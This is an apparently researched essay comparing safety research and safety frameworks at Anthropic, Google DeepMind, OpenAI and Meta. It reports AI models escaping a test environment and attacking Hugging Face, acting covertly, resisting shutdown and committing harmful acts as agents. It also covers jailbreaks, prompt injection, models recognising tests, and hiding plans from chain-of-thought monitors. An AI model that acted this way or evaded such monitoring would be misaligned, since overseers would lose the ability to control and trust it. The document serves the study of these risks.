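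Google DeepMind has disclosed less about who decides what. Its February 2025 framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) lists three internal councils, including the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, that may approve the response when a model nears a dangerous level of capability. The 2026 version mentions only an "appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute could not work out which body, if any, can stop a release without the executives' agreement.

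### Anthropic's filters and sabotage reports

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find "jailbreaks", prompts that get round the training. Anthropic therefore adds classifiers to guard against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. These are separate models that check what the user types and what the main model writes. Anthropic called the first version Constitutional Classifiers because it trained them using a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and block.

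Anthropic (2026) describes, in its online log of policy changes, the safeguards it planned in October 2024. The classifier that checks the model's answer updates its score as the answer appears. A slower monitoring system uses a model that costs little to run to scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model. Staff then use newly discovered jailbreaks to retrain the classifiers. The plan also lets Anthropic loosen the safeguards for vetted users, such as safety testers, who have a legitimate need for answers that the filters would block.

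Anthropic switched on this level of protection for some models in May 2025. It adopted the filters as a precaution, without knowing for certain whether its models had become dangerous enough to need them. In a post explaining the 2026 rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can no longer show that the risk is low, but they can't show that it is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

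Anthropic also publishes reports on the risk of sabotage by its own models. AI companies increasingly use their models for research, and a model with the wrong goals could tamper with the training of its successor or with the evidence that people use to judge whether it is safe. Anthropic published a report on this risk for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic had concluded that the model fell short of the company's threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to establish and depended more on subjective judgement than it liked.

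Testing for sabotage is hard because a model may notice the test and behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers at Anthropic studied this awareness in a Claude Sonnet model using activation steering, which strengthens or weakens a particular concept by changing the model's internal signals as it runs. If a model behaves worse after researchers weaken its sense of being tested, they have reason to distrust its good results. Neel Nanda, who heads the equivalent team at Google DeepMind, draws on this work in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) and notes that the simple technique beat more complex ones.

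### Google DeepMind's plan for AI that outperforms most experts

In April 2025, thirty current and former Google DeepMind employees published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a long paper on how they hope to prevent AI from severely harming humanity as a whole. They consider systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and think it plausible that such systems will exist by 2030. The paper is a research strategy, so its value depends more on its reasoning than on any one experiment.

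The paper divides the dangers into four areas. Misuse is a person deliberately using AI to do harm, and misalignment is the AI knowingly acting against its developer's intentions. Mistakes are harms the AI did not foresee. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. The paper deals with misuse and misalignment. It leaves out mistakes because ordinary testing and safety engineering should handle them, and structural risks because they often need new laws or institutions.

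The first line of defence against misalignment is to train a model with the right goals. People can't easily supervise a system that is better than them at a task, so the researchers want AI to help people check the system's work, a method they call amplified oversight. They also want to work out which situations the training must cover for the model to behave well in others.

The second line of defence is meant to work even if this training fails. Shah and colleagues take an approach from computer security and treat the model like an employee who may be a traitor. They would limit what it can access and have other systems monitor it. They warn against training the model on what the monitor finds, because the model might learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

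Before releasing a model, developers would write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough. It could show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or that the safeguards withstand attack. Testers who attack the safeguards against misuse would get unfair advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real criminal might try much harder than they do.

The plan has a large gap, which its authors acknowledge. It relies on AI improving without sudden jumps, so that they can find out what doesn't work while the stakes are still low. If AI went in one step from a chatbot to a system that could do all human work, they think they would very likely have missed some major problem. They also leave superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to later research.

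### A change of direction in interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models, a goal many researchers in the field had held for years. Reverse-engineering a model would be like reconstructing a program's source code from its machine instructions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published at the end of 2025, instead recommends picking a proxy task, a measurable problem in today's models that stands in for a safety problem researchers expect later. One example is getting a model to reveal a goal that researchers have secretly trained into it.

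Researchers should then try the simplest method first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and invent something new only if that fails. They can still pursue projects out of curiosity, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check whether the insight is real. The Future of Life Institute reports that the team made the change partly because the field had succeeded with a very incomplete understanding of the models. For example, researchers had drawn out hidden goals and suppressed a model's awareness of its situation.

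One reader of the post objected to the new approach, arguing that people can rarely say in advance how the most important discoveries will prove useful, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. The objection has force if safety depends on a deep theory of how models work, but such a theory may take decades, and Nanda's team is betting that there isn't time to wait for one.

### How this differs from making a product safe

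A product team usually starts from a complaint, a lawsuit or a failed test. Shah and colleagues point out that severe risks require a different approach, because nobody can wait for the first catastrophe before deciding how to prevent it. They also exclude mistakes, which take up much of ordinary product safety, and study models that work against their developers.

A company also gains little in the short term from publishing such work. The sabotage report gives customers no new feature, and Google DeepMind's account of its disappointing interpretability results may save competitors some time. The company benefits less directly, through a good reputation, easier recruitment and perhaps some influence over regulation. The classifiers are a partial exception, since they let Anthropic sell a model it might otherwise consider too risky to release.

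Outsiders use and extend the research. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out the field's unsolved questions. Staff from both companies wrote it with researchers from non-profits such as Apollo Research and universities such as Harvard and MIT. In August 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Goodfire organised a meeting of academic and industry researchers on the next five years of interpretability. In his contribution to the meeting, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) remarks that people in the field are used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

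Some of that scepticism comes from people who worry a great deal about AI. Members of the Future of Life Institute's panel objected that "detection is not prevention", meaning that a company may discover that a model is dangerous and still have no way of making it safe. A large body of published work shows that a company takes the problem seriously enough to fund research on it, but doesn't show whether the research will work on much more capable models.

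### What Google DeepMind's position implies

Among these three companies, the strength of a company's ties to effective altruism is a poor predictor of how many papers it publishes. Google DeepMind has weaker ties than Anthropic but nearly as many papers in the narrow count, and it has far more than OpenAI, whose ties were once far stronger.

A company doesn't need an unusual legal structure to produce this work either. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose charter gives it a social purpose alongside profit, and an outside trust can choose a growing share of its board. But Google DeepMind is part of an ordinary company that makes most of its money from advertising. Meta does too, yet it publishes far less on extreme risks, so the advertising business cannot explain the gap between it and Google DeepMind.

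Rohin Shah and Sebastian Farquhar, the two Google DeepMind researchers known to have identified as effective altruists, both helped write the company's main safety documents. They worked on the April 2025 plan, of which Shah is the first author, and were among the eight people credited with developing the first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* in 2024. Nobody has established how many of their colleagues share their views. A narrower version of the hypothesis could therefore still be true, that a handful of committed researchers can build a large programme if senior managers support them. Shah and Farquhar evidently had that support, since Demis Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg were among the leaders who oversaw the framework.

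Google DeepMind publishes many times more papers on generative AI as a whole than Anthropic does, so extreme risks take up a much larger share of Anthropic's research. Strong ties may affect how much attention a company gives to catastrophic risks, while its size affects how many papers it publishes on them. If so, other large companies could match Anthropic's output on extreme risks with a small fraction of their researchers, and a lack of money is a poor excuse for publishing little.

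Google DeepMind is also an imperfect test because other organisations influenced its programme. In its first framework, it cites Anthropic's policy from the year before and thanks METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for its expertise. Anthropic claims some credit for Google DeepMind and OpenAI adopting similar frameworks within months of its own. Nanda's use of Anthropic's findings is another example of Anthropic's influence. People close to effective altruism could have affected Google DeepMind's research without working there.

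### Retreats from the promise to pause

Delaying a model hurts a company much more than publishing research does, and both companies have weakened their earlier statements about delay. Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 included an unconditional promise to pause, which version 3.0 removed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

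Anthropic gives several reasons. Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. A single company may also be unable to provide some of the protections that future models would require. The RAND Corporation judged that fully securing a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the future requirements loosely, but says this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

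Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are as good. A model counts as highly capable if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The policy doesn't require delay in the most worrying situation, a close race against careless competitors. Anthropic added in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

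The argument about competitors is reasonable, but Anthropic could just as easily have made it in 2023. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word. Holden Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* accepts that people could easily have taken the old policy as binding and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and had urged him to hold the company to it.

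Google DeepMind gave up less, partly because its original commitment was weaker. The Future of Life Institute quotes version 1.0 of the company's framework as saying that it "would put on hold further deployment or development" if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready. But the full sentence adds an alternative, "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. In version 2.0, the response "may involve" a pause. The Institute found no commitment to pause in versions 3.0 and 3.1.

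Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) still requires approval before the public release of a model that has reached a dangerous level. Google can continue developing the model before the safeguards for release are finished if it considers the model adequately protected against theft. One way to meet that condition is to match the security of similar models. Google also considers whether a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add less risk. Competitors' behaviour therefore affects what both companies require of themselves.

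During the same period, Google DeepMind extended its framework to more of the dangers its researchers study. Version 1.0 left misaligned AI to future work. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the September 2025 version covered models that might stop people from shutting them down or modifying them. Version 3.1 set a formal threshold for models that can evade basic oversight and provided for checks on their use inside the company. As the framework became more thorough about loss of control, Google DeepMind removed its language on pausing.

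Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without regulation. According to the Future of Life Institute, both have since expressed support for a pause, but only if the leading companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the Institute's reviewers said OpenAI and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges. The retreat therefore includes both Anthropic, which has the strongest ties to effective altruism, and Meta, which has hardly any, even though these companies publish very different amounts of research.

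## OpenAI before and after its effective-altruist-linked people left

OpenAI lost most of its known links to effective altruism between 2021 and 2024 and kept publishing safety research. Comparing OpenAI before and after these departures avoids some of the problems of comparing it with Meta or Google DeepMind, whose businesses and histories differ. But the comparison is messy because people left in stages and OpenAI hired replacements.

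### Who left, and which of them had ties

The first group, which included Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark and Ben Mann, left around the start of 2021 to found Anthropic. All four have documented ties to effective altruism. OpenAI soon rebuilt its safety staff. Jan Leike arrived from DeepMind in January 2021. Johannes Heidecke, who later became head of safety, joined as an analyst the same year, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

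After the board briefly dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, three directors focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) lost their seats, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI*. They were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever. Toner and McCauley were among the outside directors whom VentureBeat had linked to effective altruism. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, has no well-documented tie to the movement. Altman had earlier berated Toner for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024). Safety research could therefore cause conflict at OpenAI even while the board included people sympathetic to effective altruism.

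Leike and Sutskever led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI created in 2023 to work out how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its computing resources, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 in a glimpse into the future of AGI* reported. Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike, who had reportedly identified with effective altruism, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

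Kokotajlo estimated that by August 2024 only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. Goldman names eight more who had left, including co-founder John Schulman, but doesn't say what they thought of effective altruism, so it would be wrong to assume that everyone who left was an effective altruist.

OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in early 2026. This matters less than the team's name suggests, because OpenAI had created it in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

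Achiam, Heidecke, former safety team leader Sandhini Agarwal and head of ethics Chloé Bakalar all left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) doesn't connect any of the four to effective altruism. The chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer left in the same period, so these departures were partly a wider leadership change before an expected stock-market listing.

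OpenAI also put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Stan notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, but Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that no one disputes the report's statement that different senior staff now handle biological and cyber risks. The paper counts cover an earlier period, so they cannot show the effects of these changes.

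### The number of papers

OpenAI's narrow count rose from 2 papers in 2023 to 12 in 2024, then fell to 9 in 2025. Its 5 papers in the first five months of 2026 amount to a yearly rate of 12. The count was lowest in 2023, when the effective altruism movement had connections on OpenAI's board and in the leadership of its alignment research, which suggests that the movement's influence did not translate directly into papers.

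Timing explains some of this, since the Superalignment team started in mid-2023 and published its first results that December, so its work would mostly have appeared in 2024. The yearly totals do not separate papers from before and after May 2024. Even a split by date would be unreliable, because people who left that spring may have started papers that came out in the autumn. The 2025 figures better reflect OpenAI's output without the people who left, and they show a fall of only three papers.

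Google DeepMind's total also fell over the same two years, from 11 to 9, without comparable departures, so OpenAI's decline may have had little to do with people leaving. Anthropic's total rose from 11 to 20, and OpenAI's share of the three companies' combined papers fell from 35% in 2024 to 24% in 2025. It was 25% in early 2026.

Another count is more favourable to OpenAI. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) found that the share of safety research rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. It covered 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards, and used a language model to classify each title as safety-related or not.

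This count covers only what companies choose to put on their main websites, and a few posts can change the result. A reader of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that it left out many of Anthropic's safety posts, which appear only on the company's separate alignment site. OpenAI has a similar site, the *Alignment Research Blog*, where staff post informal updates on work that may never become a paper. One update describes a more efficient way to find conversations worth checking for safety problems.

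OpenAI may also have held research back. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish work about the risks of AGI, and said that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was considered appropriate to publish. He is a critic of the company, but Fortune also reported that Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left in October 2024, had faced problems over what he wanted to publish. If these accounts are right, OpenAI's totals partly reflect how willing it was to publish, not just how much safety research its staff did.

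### From weak supervisors to models that explain their reasoning

In its best-known project, the Superalignment team studied how people could supervise AI more capable than themselves. No such AI existed yet, so the team had a small model supervise a large one instead. The small model labeled examples, often wrongly, and the researchers trained the large model on those labels. They then tested whether the large model copied the small model's mistakes or outperformed that model.

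OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) reported that GPT-4, supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2, outperformed its supervisor and did almost as well as GPT-3.5. GPT-4 solved some hard problems that the small model had got wrong. The experiment gave researchers a way to study how people might supervise superhuman AI without having a superhuman model, though a small model's mistakes may differ from those people would make.

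OpenAI's later work is more closely connected to models that people already use. In December 2024 it published deliberative alignment, a method of teaching a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Researchers show the model the rules and collect examples in which it applies them well. They train it on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so it has to remember them. In a second stage, another model that can see the rules scores its answers, and training rewards the good ones. OpenAI reported that its o1 models resisted jailbreaks better than the older GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests.

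That would help any chatbot company, but in September 2025 OpenAI and the non-profit Apollo Research applied the same method to scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own. They taught models rules against covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user, and tested them in situations unlike those in training. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. The result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the models often recognized that they were being tested, and this alone reduced their covert actions.

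Another group at OpenAI studied why a little bad training can make a model bad in general. In 2025 they trained GPT-4o to give wrong answers in a narrow area, such as health advice, and found that it also became malicious on unrelated subjects. They also found a pattern of activity inside the model that was associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the model misbehave more, and weakening it made it behave better. Training on a few hundred good examples largely undid the damage. OpenAI did this interpretability research on a deliberately misbehaving model after Superalignment ended, when it might have been expected to drop such work.

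### Whether people can trust a model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. If this text accurately reflects how a model decides what to do, people or other models can read it and catch bad intentions early. But a model penalized for what it writes may learn to hide its intentions, the same danger that Google DeepMind's researchers saw in training on a monitor's findings.

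In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), OpenAI researchers tested how well this kind of monitoring works. They gave models tasks where the models might cheat or take a hint without admitting it, and asked a second model to detect this. The second model did much better when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions and final answer. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor, and current reasoning training did not seem to make monitoring much harder, though that could change with more training or different kinds of models.

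In early 2026 OpenAI also reported that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought when told to do so. This helps monitoring, because a model that can't easily control its chain of thought will find it harder to conceal a plan there. Grading chains of thought during training could accidentally teach models to conceal their plans, and the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI found it had unintentionally graded some while training models it later released. OpenAI fixed the error and found no clear evidence that monitoring had become less reliable.

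OpenAI now uses this research in its own operations. A powerful model reviews the full record of the actions and reasoning of the company's internal coding agents, and alerts staff if an agent seems to be going against a user's wishes or breaking security rules. It checks all standard uses of these agents inside the company. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in summer 2026, citing its wide range of tests and its work with outside evaluators.

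*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and it failed in important new ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests. That same summer, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

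### Weaker conditions for release

OpenAI first published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, a month after the board crisis. It set risk levels from low to critical and allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or below.

The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to release a model with "high" capabilities if the safeguards are good enough. The first version also judged risk after safeguards, so this is only partly new. The more important change is that, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI says it "may adjust its requirements" if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

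OpenAI still commits to halting development of a model that reaches the critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards. But company leaders can overrule the internal Safety Advisory Group, and the framework does not require OpenAI to tell any outside body when a model exceeds the company's limit for unacceptable risk. Anthropic has also made some of its commitments depend on what competitors do, so the loss of effective altruists cannot by itself explain why OpenAI did the same.

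### Did the research move to Anthropic?

Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, within weeks of resigning from OpenAI, and Schulman followed in August, though he stayed only about six months. Anthropic's output then rose sharply while OpenAI's fell, as one would expect if the researchers had taken their work with them.

Research on how a weak model can supervise a strong one also moved to Anthropic, although OpenAI had published its experiment and anyone could have taken up the problem without hiring the people who started it. Anthropic has since used AI agents to look for better methods. For comparison, two of its researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising existing methods. On the models they tested, they closed 23% of the gap between how well the strong model performed after learning from its weak teacher and how well it could perform with good supervision.

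Anthropic published nine more papers in 2025 than in 2024, and OpenAI published three fewer. Even if all three of those papers went to Anthropic with researchers who moved there, they would account for only a third of Anthropic's increase. The departures could have had a larger effect if OpenAI would otherwise have grown as fast as Anthropic did, but nobody knows whether it would have. OpenAI probably lost some research to Anthropic, though not enough to end its own programme.

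### Commercial reasons to continue

OpenAI may have continued its safety research because the research is useful to the company with or without effective altruists on staff. Delaney and colleagues identify reputation, regulatory compliance and better products as three commercial motives for such research. Deliberative alignment plainly improves OpenAI's products, and a company that relies on coding agents has good reason to monitor them.

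Commercial motives explain some of OpenAI's other work less well. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little reason to deliberately build misaligned models, and thought progress on this research might be slow without support from governments, philanthropists or universities. OpenAI did such research anyway in 2025. In February 2026, it committed its $7.5 million to the UK-run Alignment Project. The sum is small for OpenAI and the gift brought good publicity, but the outside researchers' results may help its competitors just as much.

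OpenAI also kept ties with people who worry about catastrophe. It mentors new researchers at MATS, and it hired Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who are listed first on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper that urged AI companies to keep models' reasoning readable. In October 2026 OpenAI fired both of them and a colleague, Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety before its short-term interests. Korbak said that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Whoever is right, OpenAI still employed people in 2026 who took these risks seriously enough to challenge it.

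### What earlier staff left behind

OpenAI also kept some of the people and ideas from its earlier safety teams. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), the full account of the weak-supervisor experiment, has twelve authors. Five are on Goldman's list of people who had left by August 2024. Of the other seven, Manas Joglekar later worked on deliberative alignment and Bowen Baker on monitoring models' reasoning. Kokotajlo said some of those who stayed after Superalignment ended had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

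OpenAI could still benefit from the ideas of people who had left, including ideas they developed elsewhere. Dario Amodei helped develop training from human feedback while he was at OpenAI, and the company has built on that method ever since. OpenAI's deliberative alignment resembles Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022.

Arb Research, whose review of the field received money from Coefficient Giving, found that OpenAI had several safety teams in 2025 but no named successor to Superalignment and no public alignment agenda. Individual researchers can keep working on a subject for years without a dedicated team or a public agenda, but their work is then easier to interrupt when managers reorganise teams or the researchers leave.

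OpenAI's history is good evidence that a company can keep publishing research on extreme risks after losing most of its known effective altruists, but much weaker evidence that a company would start such research without them. By the time the Superalignment team broke up, OpenAI already had experienced researchers, established methods and a reputation for working on the problem, all of which a company that never hired such a group would lack at the start.

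## Meta: from open-source security tools to a frontier safety report

Meta's safety work used to be mostly for other developers. Meta let anyone download its Llama models and published tools to make products built on them safer. In 2025 it created a research unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and a year later it published a long report on whether its latest model could contribute to a catastrophe.

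### Tools for people who use Llama

Meta can't filter a model's answers or see how people use it after they download it, so it gave them filters to run themselves. Llama Guard, first released in December 2023, is a classifier that reads a user's request or a chatbot's reply and labels it safe or unsafe, based on a list of harmful subjects. The app using it can then block anything labeled unsafe. Anthropic's classifiers work similarly, but Anthropic runs them itself, while developers who use Llama can leave Llama Guard out.

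A later tool, LlamaFirewall, protects AI agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. According to Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, its defences include classifiers that check the text going into the model and an audit of the model's chain of thought for signs of trouble. OpenAI also monitors chains of thought, but mainly to catch a model that misbehaves on its own, while LlamaFirewall mainly defends against outside attackers.

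Meta also released CyberSecEval, a set of tests that check whether a model writes insecure code or helps with cyberattacks. Meta has since added tests of how well AI helps defenders, such as AutoPatchBench, which measures how well models repair security flaws.

Meta published Llama Guard and CyberSecEval in 2023, yet the narrow count includes no Meta research from that year. Excluding Llama Guard is reasonable because it mostly blocks ordinary harmful content. CyberSecEval is harder to exclude because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all treat help with cyberattacks as a possible cause of catastrophe. Counting it would not bring Meta's total near those of the other three. But five of Meta's nine papers date from 2024, so the company was already doing some research on extreme risks before it created the new unit.

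### Is an open model safer?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a 2024 post that open models are inherently safer than closed ones. According to the Future of Life Institute, his reasons were that anyone can see how an open model works, many people can look for its faults, and no single company controls the technology. Meta (2025) added in its first safety framework that outsiders can test open models independently, and that this improves the science of measuring risk.

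Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, also defended open models. He thought language models were far from human-level intelligence and that fears of AI wiping out humanity were misplaced. If he is right, releasing models openly does little harm, and the greater danger is that a few companies control them.

Critics reply that anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and that the developer can't take the weights back. This weakens the comparison with ordinary open-source software. When someone finds a flaw in a web browser, users have good reason to install the corrected version, but a criminal with a dangerous model has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

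Meta now accepts much of this. Its current framework requires tests of open models to account for attackers who train them further. Before releasing a model's weights, Meta would train the model in dangerous subjects to see how capable it could become. The 2025 framework's safeguards included misuse filters and location-based blocks on users, but neither would stop someone who runs a model on their own computer.

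Openness has helped safety researchers, which is a good argument for releasing a model with modest abilities. That argument is much weaker for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the harm from a single misuse could outweigh the benefit of years of research.

Zuckerberg has become more cautious about open source. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what" it chose to open source, the Future of Life Institute reports. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the new model as proprietary and a clean break from Llama, although Zuckerberg said the Muse family would also include open models. Safety may not have been the only reason for the change. Llama had met with a lukewarm response, and Meta might not want to give away the work of a new unit that cost billions to staff and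 equip, a figure reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026).

### Two versions of the safety framework

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it would concentrate on these urgent dangers instead of "a wide range of theoretical risks". The framework mentioned deception by a model only as a possible cause of unreliable test results.

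Meta replaced this framework on 7 April 2026. The table compares the two versions.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Main standard for the highest risk level | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Further development could "substantially contribute" to one |
| Response at the "critical" level | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
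| Response at the "high" level | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Who decides | A leadership team | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Publication | Research papers and model cards | A safety report for each major new model |

The Future of Life Institute objects that Meta gave up its only firm promise to halt development. The change is smaller than the new labels suggest, because the first version already let Meta resume development of a critical model once it had found adequate safeguards. The second version allows development to continue only if safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". But it doesn't clearly require Meta to pause while it investigates, as the first version did.

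The new version is also stricter in one way. Under the old standard, a model counted as critical only if the catastrophe would not happen without it. Hardly any model would meet that standard, because an attacker could usually find another model or method. Under the new standard, the model only has to be a material factor. The framework therefore applies to more models, but it gives Meta more freedom to continue with them.

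Meta also changed its definition of a frontier model. The 2025 glossary limited the term to models that exceeded the most advanced ones available, although the introduction also included models that matched them. Under the glossary's definition, a company behind its competitors could have avoided its own framework. The new definition includes any model likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models.

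The same two officials oversee the tests, set the risk level and approve the release. The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also leads Meta's effort to catch up with its competitors, so he has a strong incentive to judge the safeguards good enough. Meta's board has general oversight, but the Future of Life Institute recommends that Meta set up a way to audit whether it follows the framework.

### How Meta tests for loss of control

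Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot regain that ability. It looks for two earlier failures: people can no longer tell before release whether a model is safe, or they can no longer monitor it in use. It doesn't try to list every disaster that might follow a loss of control.

The tests have two stages. In the first, Meta checks whether a model can do software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours, deliberately change its performance on a test, or pursue a conflicting side task while still doing its main job. Meta rates the model "moderate or lower" if it can do none of these, and otherwise gives it harder tests, such as evading a monitoring system.

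Meta also requires models that reach certain levels of ability to meet limits on how they tend to behave. It gives two examples, which it says it may revise. A model must score at least 40% on MASK, a test of whether it stays honest under pressure, and no more than 50% on a test of harmful behaviour by agents. These limits are lenient, since a model could be dishonest in more than half of the MASK cases and still pass.

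The example for biological weapons is also lenient. A model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of dangerous requests on the BioTIER test, but only 40% when users try to get round its safeguards. Still, putting numbers in the framework lets outsiders compare them with the results. Meta also discusses the risk that AI could copy itself, acquire money and computing power, or make people so dependent that they lose the skill to oversee it, but it has not yet set thresholds for any of these dangers.

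### What Meta found in Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, the day after it published the new framework. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, runs to more than 150 pages. Meta rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. The new framework dropped the words "Do not release", which might have applied to Muse Spark. The old framework may also have permitted the release once the safeguards were in place, but its wording would have made the decision harder to defend.

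The biological results are the most worrying. In some tests of laboratory troubleshooting and biological knowledge, Muse Spark did substantially better than human experts. Meta also tested it on the practical obstacles to acquiring, producing and using a weapon, where it scored 50% on biological threats and 67% on chemical ones. The best of three unnamed open models scored 56% and 53%. A determined person could therefore get much of the same help from a model that no company can monitor. This makes Muse Spark less of an additional danger, but it is also a reason for caution about releasing weights.

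Muse Spark was less capable at hacking. It solved 65% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of professional-level security puzzles, while Anthropic had reported 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. It completed none of the ten scenarios in a more realistic set of attacks. Meta rated the cyber risk "moderate or lower", which seems well supported.

It gave loss of control the same rating. Muse Spark was not good enough at AI research to speed up development faster than Meta could test new models. It also struggled to pursue a hidden goal without doing its main task worse, so it would have had trouble deceiving a monitor. Meta relied more on these limits than on good behaviour, and the behavioural results were mixed.

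| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses dangerous biology requests (higher is safer) | 98.0% | 75.4% | 95.4% | 59.2% |
| Stays honest under pressure (higher is safer) | 89.1% | 90.3% | 83.4% | 44.1% |
| Jailbreaks for cyber misuse succeed (lower is safer) | 9.0% | 59.0% | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Jailbreaks over several messages succeed (lower is safer) | 44.6% | 37.6% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
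| Prompt injections succeed (lower is safer) | 11.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| Harmful acts as an agent (lower is safer) | 47.7% | 0% | 0% | 51.4% |

The last row comes from the Agentic Misalignment test, in which a model works as an agent and may do something harmful, for example to avoid being shut down. Muse Spark did so in nearly half of the cases. This is apparently the test for which the framework gives 50% as an example limit. Muse Spark's rate was just over two percentage points below that limit, which would apply only to a more capable model. A more capable model with the same tendencies would be a serious concern.

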